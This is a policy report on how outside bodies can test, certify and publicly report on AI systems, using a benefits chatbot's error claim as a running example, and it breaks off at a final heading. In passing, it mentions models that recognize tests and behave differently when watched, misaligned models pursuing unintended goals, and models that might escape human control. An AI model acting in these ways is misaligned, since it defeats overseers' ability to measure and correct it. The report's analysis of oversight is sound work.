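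Questions and answers are enough to check the benefits chatbot's 2% claim. Access to the model's weights could help the agency learn more about the cause of the errors, but it would still need the same random sample of questions and the same graders, and its estimate of the error rate would be no more precise.

Deeper access matters more for claims that a model can't do something. A model could behave worse than anything testers find, as Bengio and colleagues point out. They note that some researchers try to narrow this gap by testing versions that don't refuse requests, giving models tools, or slightly modifying their weights. If a few hours of retraining made a seemingly harmless model good at hacking, the model probably had most of the ability already. Access to the internal workings might also help with models that recognize tests. A researcher who found the pattern of activity that accompanies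 this recognition could suppress it and see whether the model behaved worse.

Evaluators can learn about a company's conduct from its documents. A company that discovers worrying behavior in its model may fix it or play it down, and questioning the model would not show which. Bengio and colleagues found that safety audits of AI organizations were still uncommon. They also treat what level of access each kind of evaluation needs as an open problem, so an agency can't yet look it up in a standard.

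### Testing without giving away the model or the questions

AI companies worry that someone will steal their weights, since a thief would then have the product. Testers worry that their questions will end up in training data, and the benefits agency also has to protect the applicants who typed its questions. In an ordinary test, either the company has to trust the tester with its weights or the tester has to trust the company with its questions.

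AITE's solution is for both sides to trust NIST, which treats data and models as controlled unclassified information, meaning information that isn't secret but that the government must safeguard. That may work well for many models, but a frontier company could still hesitate to send its most valuable weights outside the company. Bengio and colleagues describe a more ambitious ideal, double-blind testing, in which the evaluator can't access the model's weights and the developer can't find out exactly which tests the evaluator ran.

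CAISI is researching methods of this kind with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops open-source software for secure computing. Their agreement, described in NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), covers tests in which the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential. They will use OpenMined's PySyft software, which lets researchers analyze data without seeing it or getting a copy, as explained in ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. For the benefits agency, the process could go like this:

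1. The agency keeps its 2,500 real questions on its own server and gives outside testers invented ones in the same format.
2. The testers write their program and fix its bugs using the invented questions.
3. The agency checks that the program won't copy out anything private, then runs it on the real questions.
4. The testers receive only the result, such as 50 materially wrong answers.

This hides the questions from the testers, but the model still has to read them. If it runs on the AI company's servers, the company could read them too. One way to prevent that is to use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip whose contents are hidden even from the machine's owner. The company loads its model in encrypted form, the agency does the same with its questions, and only the score comes out. Both sides still have to trust the chip and the software running on it, but not each other.

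Testers find faulty answer keys and cheating by reading transcripts, which they can't do if they see only the score. The agency and the company could agree to release a random sample of transcripts, say 50 of the 2,500, which would expose 2% of the questions. A sample of that size would almost certainly include an example of a fault that affects one answer in ten, but would miss a fault that affects one in a hundred about 60% of the time.

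Bengio and colleagues think secure testing is known to be possible and that much of the remaining work is engineering, but they see a gap between what is possible and what anyone has put in place. The OpenMined project is a step toward closing that gap. However, NIST describes it as research that will inform voluntary standards, and the agency can't just sign up to use it.

### Money and staff

For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI, according to wording reproduced by Federal Budget IQ. That wording sets no minimum for CAISI.

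In April, the administration requested much more money for fiscal year 2027, which began in October. The request would raise CAISI's budget to $27 million and NIST's total for AI to $73 million, and pay for 34 new AI positions, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). About $5 million of the increase was for work that included researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models. Two months after the request, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models.

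The House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed less for CAISI, up to $15 million, part of which would fund a new grant program on securing AI chips and verifying their location. The committee also wanted NIST to write a security framework for AI systems and guidance on open-source models, both within 180 days. The House bill would cut NIST's research funding outside earmarked projects by $119 million, to $725 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. CAISI could therefore gain money while the NIST laboratories it works with lose it. In November, the Associated Press still put the center's allocation at $10 million a year.

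Estimates of the gap with Britain vary. The Associated Press figure of one-eighth implies a British budget of about $80 million. The Software & Information Industry Association said in February, in endorsements published by Senator Todd Young, that the British institute had ten times the funding and staff, which implies about $100 million. Even the administration's full request would give CAISI only about a quarter to a third of the British budget. The comparison somewhat understates the American effort, because other federal bodies, such as the National Security Agency, also have testing work. The two institutes also do some of their work together. By September 2025, according to NIST, they had jointly found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, which the companies then improved.

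More money alone would not solve CAISI's hiring problem. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for nearly all government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. Some researchers also own shares in AI companies, which makes it harder for the government to hire them. CAISI has had no permanent director since July, and the head of NIST is filling in.

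### A national AI laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization, proposes getting around the pay cap with a National AI Laboratory sponsored by the Department of Commerce. It would be a federally funded research and development center, so the government would pay for it but a university or nonprofit would run it. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology manages, works this way. The AI laboratory could pay more than the civil service and give researchers more freedom to publish than they would have at an AI company.

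The proposal describes a prototype and a full version. The prototype, with a few dozen researchers and support staff, might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which has about 700 staff and a budget of around $130 million. Neither version would have to build frontier models, which can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars each, but experiments on existing models would still need millions of dollars' worth of computing a year.

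Federal rules require Commerce to show that no existing source can meet the need. The federation argues that the Software Engineering Institute concentrates on defense, that Commerce's existing center, run by the nonprofit MITRE, covers cybersecurity, and that laboratories such as Los Alamos mostly use AI to advance science. This makes a good case that the government lacks a place for broad evaluation of frontier models, but a weaker one that a single laboratory could handle all the testing the country needs.

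A central laboratory makes sense for work that is the same for every user of a model, such as negotiating access to its weights, building a secure enclave and hiring specialists in drawing out hidden abilities. To test finished systems, however, it would have to borrow patient records and nurses from hospitals, and applicants' questions and staff who know the rules from the benefits agency. Even then, it might miss something a caseworker would quickly spot. The most sensible division is probably for a central laboratory to test models and develop methods, and for sector facilities to test systems with real users.

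Sector facilities could end up using incompatible methods or going easy on an industry they depend on for data. But a single laboratory concentrates the risk. If it chose a poor method, the mistake would affect everyone relying on it, and if its sponsor silenced it, there might be nobody else with the same access.

The federation acknowledges problems at existing centers of this type, including micromanagement by sponsors, missions that keep expanding, and contract renewals with too little transparency. Setting one up also takes about 18 months. If Commerce gave notice in January 2027, the laboratory would open in mid-2028. AI companies would probably have replaced their current models several times by then.

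Oversight could be a bigger difficulty, because the rules require the government to have enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work, and the federation expects CAISI to provide it. At current funding, CAISI would have $10 million and no permanent director, and would oversee a laboratory with perhaps 13 times its budget. The prototype would be easier to supervise and quicker to correct, so it looks like the better place to start. Its contract should specify whether it can publish an unwelcome result without Commerce's permission.

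## Choosing who tests and keeping them independent

The benefits agency could check the 2% claim itself, or it could ask the AI company behind its chatbot, a federal testing center or a private firm to do it. Each would be well placed to do part of the work, but each would also have some reason to judge the chatbot leniently.

### Four kinds of tester

| | AI company | Buying agency | Federal testing center | Outside private body |
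|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Everything, including training data and incident reports | The finished chatbot and its users' questions | Whatever the company agrees to share, sometimes with safeguards off | Whatever the contract allows |
| Expertise | Knows the model best but may know little about disability benefits | Knows the benefit rules but may have few AI testers | Strong on cyberattacks and weapons, short of staff | Varies widely |
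| Cost | Low per test, because the staff and computers are already there | High if every agency tests alone | Taxpayers pay once, and many agencies can use the results | Fees, plus months of negotiation over access |
| Incentives | Find faults before customers do, but launch on time | Get a chatbot that works, but defend the decision to buy it | Protect the public, but keep the administration happy | Keep a good reputation, but keep the client |
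| Typical failure | Plays down a fault it knows about | Accepts the seller's figures | Covers a few national security risks and little else | Agrees to look at too little |

An AI company has more access to its own systems than any outside tester. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on 133 million contractor chats over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An outsider testing the public product would probably have found the filters working. But a company that tests its own systems can also choose which findings to disclose.

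The companies accept some outside testing on their own terms. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, describes it as a complement to internal testing "where appropriate", with developers choosing when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, makes a more neutral case that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise. It also cautions that evaluations are hard to design well, whoever runs them.

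The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) recommends deciding how independent an assessment should be based on its purpose. An AI company looking for bugs in next month's model can use its own engineers, since they gain nothing by misleading themselves. Independence matters more when the result is meant to convince people outside the company.

The agency could therefore split the work. The AI company would test the model, the agency would run the 2% test on real questions, and an outsider would check the agency's sampling and grading. The outside check need not cost much. If the agency had wrongly passed ten of its 500 answers, an outsider who regraded a random 100 would have about a 90% chance of catching at least one of those errors.

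### The chain from standard to accreditor

Buyers rarely know whether a tester is any good. Other industries deal with this through a chain of organizations that check one another. For bicycle helmets, a standards body specifies how hard a blow a helmet must absorb. A test laboratory drops helmets onto an anvil and measures the shock. A certifier reviews the results, may inspect the factory, and states that the helmet meets the standard. An accreditor checks that the laboratory and the certifier are competent and impartial, and can withdraw its approval if they aren't.

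Most of the rules for these bodies come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish many standards jointly.

| Link | Rules it follows | What exists for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | ISO's and IEC's own drafting procedures, for their standards | ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organization manages AI. Most AI products have no agreed pass mark |
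| Test laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | An accreditor can approve a laboratory for a particular method, but few AI methods are settled |
| Certifier of products | ISO/IEC 17065 | Some private schemes, none with general acceptance |
| Certifier of management systems | ISO/IEC 17021-1, with ISO/IEC 42006 for AI | Firms already sell accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Accreditor | ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditors approve certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 |

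The chain is complete only for management systems, meaning a company's policies and procedures. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires an organization to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, monitor its systems and correct problems, but it sets no maximum error rate.

An AI company could follow all of this and still supply a bad model. Suppose it assesses the risk of wrong benefits advice and finds that its model gets 5% of eligibility questions wrong. It records the figure, a manager accepts the risk, and a committee reviews the decision every quarter. The company could keep its certificate even though the agency's chatbot exceeded the 2% limit. The certificate also covers only the activities it names, and those might not involve the model the agency rents.

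Certifying a company's procedures has an advantage over testing a model. The certificate doesn't expire with every update, because the company's procedure for checking a new model may be as good as it was for the old one. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) treats process and outcomes as complementary evidence, each incomplete by itself.

The AICPA, an accountants' association, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, offer a new product that combines an examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its agents, which they repeat every quarter. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), whose firm Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, called the product a promising step but added that better methods don't guarantee a good assessor.

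For the most serious risks from frontier models, an accredited certifier would have nothing to certify against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science can't yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't make standardized claims about these risks that an outsider could show to be false, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. This objection is much weaker for the benefits chatbot, because the 2% claim is already precise enough for a test to show that it is false.

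Europeans have found similar gaps. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* lists quality, skills and access to information among the market's main problems. The European think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office to accredit evaluators and public money to help build the market. More money would help train assessors, but accreditors would still need agreed methods for judging them.

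### When the tested company picks and pays the tester

A company that hires its own tester can reward a favorable report with more work. Suppose a testing firm makes a profit of $300,000 a year from an AI company, and expects to keep the contract for five more years if its report is favorable and to lose it otherwise. A favorable report is then worth $1.5 million to the firm. If there is a 10% chance that a fault it played down will be discovered, honesty is more profitable only if the discovery would cost the firm more than $15 million.

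Small assessors are the most vulnerable to pressure from the AI companies they test, because one company may provide much of their income, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out. A large accounting firm could survive losing the client, but it may still want to please the company in order to sell it other services.

A company can also get a flattering report from honest testers by choosing which report to publish. Suppose its model has a serious flaw that any one tester would find 60% of the time. If the company hires five testers who work independently and publishes only the most favorable report, there is about a 92% chance that the published report misses the flaw. If it had to publish all five, there would be only about a 1% chance that they all missed it.

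The easiest method may be to narrow the tester's assignment. An AI company could ask a firm to check only whether the benefits chatbot leaks personal details, and then advertise the chatbot as "independently tested". The firm's report could be accurate, and applicants would still not know how often the chatbot's eligibility advice was wrong.

Desai sees the same weakness in the Accord, which calls for outside auditors or evaluators without defining who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation. Schellman would gain from such rules, and strict ones could shut out small research groups that know more about frontier models than most auditors do.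 Still, the Accord does leave these standards undefined. Desai also acknowledges that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each lack some of the other's skills.

Evaluators have tried to define independence themselves. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Under its proposed conditions, evaluators would keep full editorial control over their findings, and the AI companies would not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find.

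Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found large gaps in the forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1. By Bak-Coleman's reading, the standard has an employment check that misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, is lenient about family and friends, and lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Most of these gaps would be easy to close. US law, for example, already bars an accounting firm from auditing a public company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. But Bak-Coleman also points out that an evaluator may soften a report to get invited to the next evaluation. A rule against payments can't prevent that, because the reward is access.

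This can happen even without a fee. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, with access to the model for ten business days (METR, 2026). Much of the evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. To its credit, METR disclosed all of this, but the arrangement falls short of the full editorial control that the open letter demanded later that month.

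Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, isn't meaningfully independent, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works alongside some of those employees in a research center. The point about authority is the strongest, because Anthropic can end METR's role if it chooses, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor over findings it dislikes. The social ties are harder to avoid, because few people know how to evaluate frontier models and many of them have worked together.

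### Clearinghouses, licenses and certificates

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that AI companies no longer pick their own auditors. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies that opted in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The fees would also help new auditing firms enter the market. AI companies would still pay for audits, but they couldn't reward a particular auditor for a favorable report.

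*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) supports the idea with an experiment on 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people recheck some of the readings. In the second year, they also paid these auditors for accuracy. The auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then cut their emissions.

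Because the researchers changed several things at once, the result doesn't show that neutral assignment alone would be enough. The rechecks may have mattered just as much. They would also be harder to copy for AI because, unlike inspectors remeasuring a chimney, evaluators may have no agreed way to measure whether a model would deceive its users.

The clearinghouse would have weaknesses. A company that expected a bad result could decline to opt in, unless buyers or insurers insisted on it. Random assignment would also do little if only three firms in the country could do the work and two had conflicts of interest. The federation warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies and exposed them to more partisan influence. The same pressure could affect whoever oversees the clearinghouse.

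CAISI also tests models, so the federation somewhat overstates the problem when it says safety claims rest entirely on tests by companies and the vendors they select. But CAISI's tests are voluntary, and its own independence is now in doubt.

Fathom promotes a model in which a government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of harmful advice, and licenses private bodies, called independent verification organizations, to check whether companies achieve them. Companies would volunteer to be checked, usually in return for some protection in lawsuits. The model is more ambitious than Pierson's 2025 request to the White House, which was only for pilots of private verification bodies.

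Licensing verification bodies would keep test methods out of legislation, so a body could replace an outdated benchmark in a week. But the bodies would compete for customers who want to pass. A body with an easier test would attract the companies with the most to hide, and the legal protection that comes with passing would make an easy pass more valuable. The government would have to recheck some results and revoke licenses, which requires the expertise that licensing was supposed to supply.

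In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue that certificates should be based on how a system affects people once it is in use. They consider good internal procedures necessary but say these can't show whether a system is trustworthy. For high-stakes uses, they would also require evidence of benefits, since a harmless product may still be useless. Investors might welcome such a certificate. In a survey the paper cites, 73% of the 56 venture capital practitioners thought companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

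A certificate of this kind for the benefits chatbot would show whether eligible people received their money. That is more useful than an error rate but takes much longer to measure. If a claim takes six months to process, the AI company may have replaced the model before the first results arrive. The certifier would also have to separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of a new application form or a shortage of caseworkers.

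The Center for Democracy and Technology has set out eight conditions for effective outside assessment and warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the main causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. In the chatbot's case, assessors might test the model but ignore the outdated database that causes most of its mistakes, or check for data leaks but never compare its answers in English and Spanish. The AI company might then use the certificate in court against an applicant who lost a benefit. No method of choosing assessors would prevent these failures, because they result from what the scheme tells assessors to assess.

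### What transfers from medicines and financial audit

*Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, a paper from Microsoft, which builds and sells AI systems, draws on eight case studies by independent academic and industry experts. The case studies cover fields including aviation, medicines, medical devices and financial services. Medicines and financial audit are useful to compare because the tested company pays in both, but only in financial audit does it choose who judges the result.

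Drug companies run and pay for most trials of their own medicines, though the federation is right that they can't declare a new drug safe and effective on their own authority. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines the underlying data, can inspect trial sites, and decides whether the company may sell the drug. Companies pay fees that cover much of the cost of the review, but they can't take their application to a friendlier agency, so the fees give them less influence than a client would have over a private tester.

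An AI company could likewise run many of its own tests if a reviewer with authority could examine the raw results. American AI companies face no general requirement to allow such review. The benefits agency could require a small version of it in its contract, by refusing to launch the chatbot until it had seen the company's test transcripts as well as its scores.

Medicines also show the limits of testing before launch. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Because a pill's chemistry doesn't change, evidence about it accumulates in a way that evidence about a frequently updated chatbot doesn't.

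Financial auditing is closer to the current arrangement for AI, since a public company still selects and pays its auditor. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 and ruined the reputation of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act put independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor, barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and required the lead partner on an audit to step aside after five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms.

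In 2023 the board's inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The figure was 39% in 2024. Inspectors pick many of these audits because they look risky, and a deficient audit doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. Still, auditors fall short fairly often despite licensing, detailed accounting rules and a dedicated inspector, and AI assessors mostly have none of these. The inspections may be the most useful part to copy, because without them nobody would know how often audits fall short.

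### A prototype for outside assurance

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University have developed a process that an outside assessor could follow from start to finish. They call it assurance rather than auditing because it covers how an organization built a system as well as what the system does, and because it aims to improve the system, not to punish anyone.

The assessor begins with a table showing who should be responsible for what at each stage, from the first idea to monitoring after launch. Next, the assessor uses an interview guide to question leaders, designers, developers, the staff who deploy the system, its users and the people it affects. The assessor then compares their answers, along with data, models and experimental results, against a grid of good practices, and uses a report template to turn the findings into recommendations.

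Before the benefits chatbot gave anyone bad advice, the interviews could reveal that the developers and the agency each thought the other was updating the income limits. A test run before the limits changed would miss this problem.

The researchers tried the process on a large private company's tool for tagging business documents and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed six people with experience in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They concluded that the process was usable in different kinds of organization and could identify problems specific to a system. They also found that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

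This evidence is encouraging but thin. The researchers applied their own process, so a firm less committed to it might find it harder to use or miss more faults. The six experts gave their impressions of how well it would work, which is much weaker evidence than a test of whether it catches faults that other methods miss. The researchers call for larger and longer studies and don't claim to have shown that better processes lead to better outcomes.

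Their definition of a third party is also loose. It includes anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so a colleague from another department could apparently qualify. That colleague might spot the confusion over income limits as easily as an outsider, but would be in a poor position to reassure the public.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The second trial of outside review concerned a much harder claim, Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their makers didn't intend. Anthropic called this risk low in August 2026, after calling it very low in February. In its *Risk Report* (2026), it argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment throughout a model was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. One limitation it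 listed was that its models might recognize tests more often than it believed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions when Anthropic checked the text.

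Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They gave some weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, but relied mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, which is reassuring only until the models improve.

METR could not establish that the models were free of dangerous misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Because they relied on the company's own report, they had no independent way to find incidents that the company had missed or left out.

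The review is some evidence against the charge that METR does Anthropic's bidding, because a captured evaluator would probably have been less critical. But it covered only one part of the report. Another part disclosed the failure of the biological weapons filters, which The Next Web considered the report's most serious disclosure. A reader who saw only that METR had agreed with Anthropic about misalignment could easily have been too reassured.

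Five days before METR published the review, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which had announced a multiyear business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. That partnership seems hard to reconcile with the AI Evaluator Forum's condition about other commercial business.

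METR's deeper access led to two more publications on November 5, both about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An agency deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's account would want to know about that disagreement.

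The greater access came with heavier redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. Readers could see all of METR's October review, which rested on limited evidence. By November METR had much better evidence, but readers had to take more of it on trust.

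## Publishing results so that the public can rely on them

Few people applying for a disability benefit would read METR's assessments of Anthropic, redacted or not. They might notice a badge beside the agency's chatbot, or a note that experts had tested it. An official choosing between chatbots would want more detail, and a researcher would want enough to repeat the test.

### The forms that results take

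| Form | What a specialist learns | What a buyer learns | What an ordinary user learns | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report or system card: a company's long account of a model's tests and safeguards | Scores and some of the methods | The model's known weaknesses | Very little, since few users read it | How the buyer's finished product performs |
| Documentation card: a standard template | The same facts in the same order for every product | Which questions a supplier left blank | Little | Whether the answers are true |
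| Rating: a score or grade | A starting point, if the formula is public | A quick ranking | Roughly which product is better | The strengths and weaknesses behind the number |
| Label: a mark on the product | Which scheme to look up | That the product met some criteria | That somebody approved it | How well the product did |
| Certificate | The standard, scope and date | Evidence to keep with the contract | Little, unless they know the standard | Anything outside the scope |
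| Public incident register | Failures that tests missed | Problems to ask the supplier about | Warnings about products they use | How often failures happen |

An incident register depends on somebody noticing the failure. An applicant whom a chatbot wrongly turned away may never report it, because they still believe the answer. The number of reports is also hard to interpret. A chatbot with 40 complaints could still be safer than one with 10 if it answered ten times as many questions.

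Papakonstantinou and colleagues contrast AI with aviation, where reporting incidents is mandatory, and with medicines, where officials track side effects after a drug goes on sale. They found no standardized, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures in the United States. The voluntary AI Incident Database lacks the authority and coverage to substitute for one.

### Documentation cards

Many AI developers already publish model cards, which describe a model's purpose, assumptions and performance. Datasheets describe where training data came from and what it is suitable for. Because developers choose their own headings, a buyer comparing two models may find error rates by language on one card and no information about languages on the other.

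The NIST consortium's documentation templates will draw on existing practice and comments from the community. A set for the benefits chatbot might work like this:

- The dataset card would explain how the agency drew its 500 questions and which months and languages they came from.
- The AI company would fill in the model card for the model that the agency rents.
- The system card would add the agency's instructions, its database of benefit rules and the date of the last update.
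- The TEVV card would record the settings, who graded the answers, the errors they found and the margin of uncertainty.

Separate cards would help keep buyers from mistaking the rented model's score for the finished chatbot's. A standard template also makes gaps easier to spot. If every TEVV card has a box for failures found, a company that leaves it blank will probably have to explain why. Kim and colleagues likewise borrowed from business accounting, where reports follow established forms, when they designed their assurance report template. However, a company could still fill in the boxes dishonestly.

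### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) used 100 indicators to score how much 13 developers of general-purpose models disclosed. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three years, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The middle group, made up of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 36.

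The scores measure how open a company is, not how good its models are. A company that published a very high error rate and fully explained how it was measured could score better than a company that had an excellent model but published nothing about it.

Most of the companies disclosed evaluations of their main models' capabilities and risks, but they often said too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so buyers can't tell how much that overlap raised the scores.

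The average had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023, but the fall since 2024 probably overstates how much more secretive companies became. The researchers replaced many indicators and added new companies. They also made several indicators harder to satisfy, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Some of the decline was real, though. In 2024 AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

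Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a company documenting its system's limitations gives regulators, competitors and people suing it a guide to its weaknesses, while a rival that says little avoids this exposure. A known risk that the company failed to fix may look worse in court than one it never wrote down. This is a good reason to require the same basic disclosures from everyone, which would reduce the most open company's disadvantage. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want independent certification, partly because readers have little reason to believe voluntary disclosures that nobody has checked.

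### What labels do to trust

Certification would help the public only if people responded sensibly to certificates. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, 2023) surveyed 302 Swiss adults, representative of the population by age and gender. Each participant picked one low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and one high-stakes use, such as diagnosing an illness. Participants rated both uses from 0 to 100, read about a real Swiss label for digital services, and then rated both again, imagining that the AI had earned the label.

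| Rating (0–100) | Without label | With label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 | +4.6 |

The researchers reported effect sizes of 0.27 to 0.51, which they called small to medium. These effect sizes are relative to how much the changes varied from person to person. Relative to how much people's first ratings varied, the effects are only about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations.

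The study had no control group. People who rate something, read about a label and then rate the same thing again can easily guess what the researchers expect, and some may answer accordingly. The participants also never used any of the systems. The researchers disclosed that the foundation that owns the label paid 2,500 Swiss francs toward the survey, and said they had designed and analyzed the study independently.

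de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, used a stronger design, in which chance determined who saw a label. In their first experiment, 128 people, mostly in Germany, imagined applying for a job at a company that used AI to screen applicants. Those who saw a label, with an explanation of it, rated their intention to use such systems 1.1 points higher on a seven-point scale. In the second, with 232 people, a simple label raised the intention by 2.2 points and a label listing seven principles of trustworthy AI raised it by 2.5.

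The effects were smaller in the third experiment, which had 846 participants chosen to resemble the British population. The label with the principles raised trust in the system's competence from 4.3 to 5.1 and intention to use it from 3.4 to 4.0. The effects were similar for high and low stakes. They might be smaller still in real life, where most AI products have no label and don't draw attention to its absence. The researchers told the comparison group that the system had not received a label, which could have made it look worse.

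Not every study finds that labels increase trust. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), an online study with a plan registered in advance, found that seals generally made no difference to trust in AI systems, although trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advice, describes the earlier evidence on labels as mixed.

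People seem to respond to a badge, at least in imagined situations, and sometimes to who issued it. In the Swiss survey, 49% wanted the government to award AI labels, 37% preferred a nongovernmental organization and only 5% a company. There is much less evidence that people respond to how well a system did in its tests. Neither the Swiss label nor the labels in *Beyond Black Boxes* included an accuracy figure. The longer of the *Beyond Black Boxes* labels won more trust by naming principles, with no extra evidence that the system followed them.

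Experience with an AI system may affect people's trust in it more than a certificate does. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a consulting company's summary of an academic study, describes an experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, participants trusted a certified system slightly more than an uncertified one (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). After they had used it, its reliability mattered most, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect on trust. People felt more let down by a certified system that performed badly than by an uncertified one that did. The certificate did help people using an unreliable system, by making them more likely to follow its advice when the advice was right.

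This correction depends on users finding out how well the system did. *Understanding How Information Asymmetries About AI System Capabilities Affect Market Outcomes* (2026) notes that people often can't check an AI system's quality even after using it. Someone who believes the benefits chatbot's wrong answer and never applies may keep trusting the chatbot, so a badge could mislead them for much longer than it misled people in the experiment.

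### When more trust does harm

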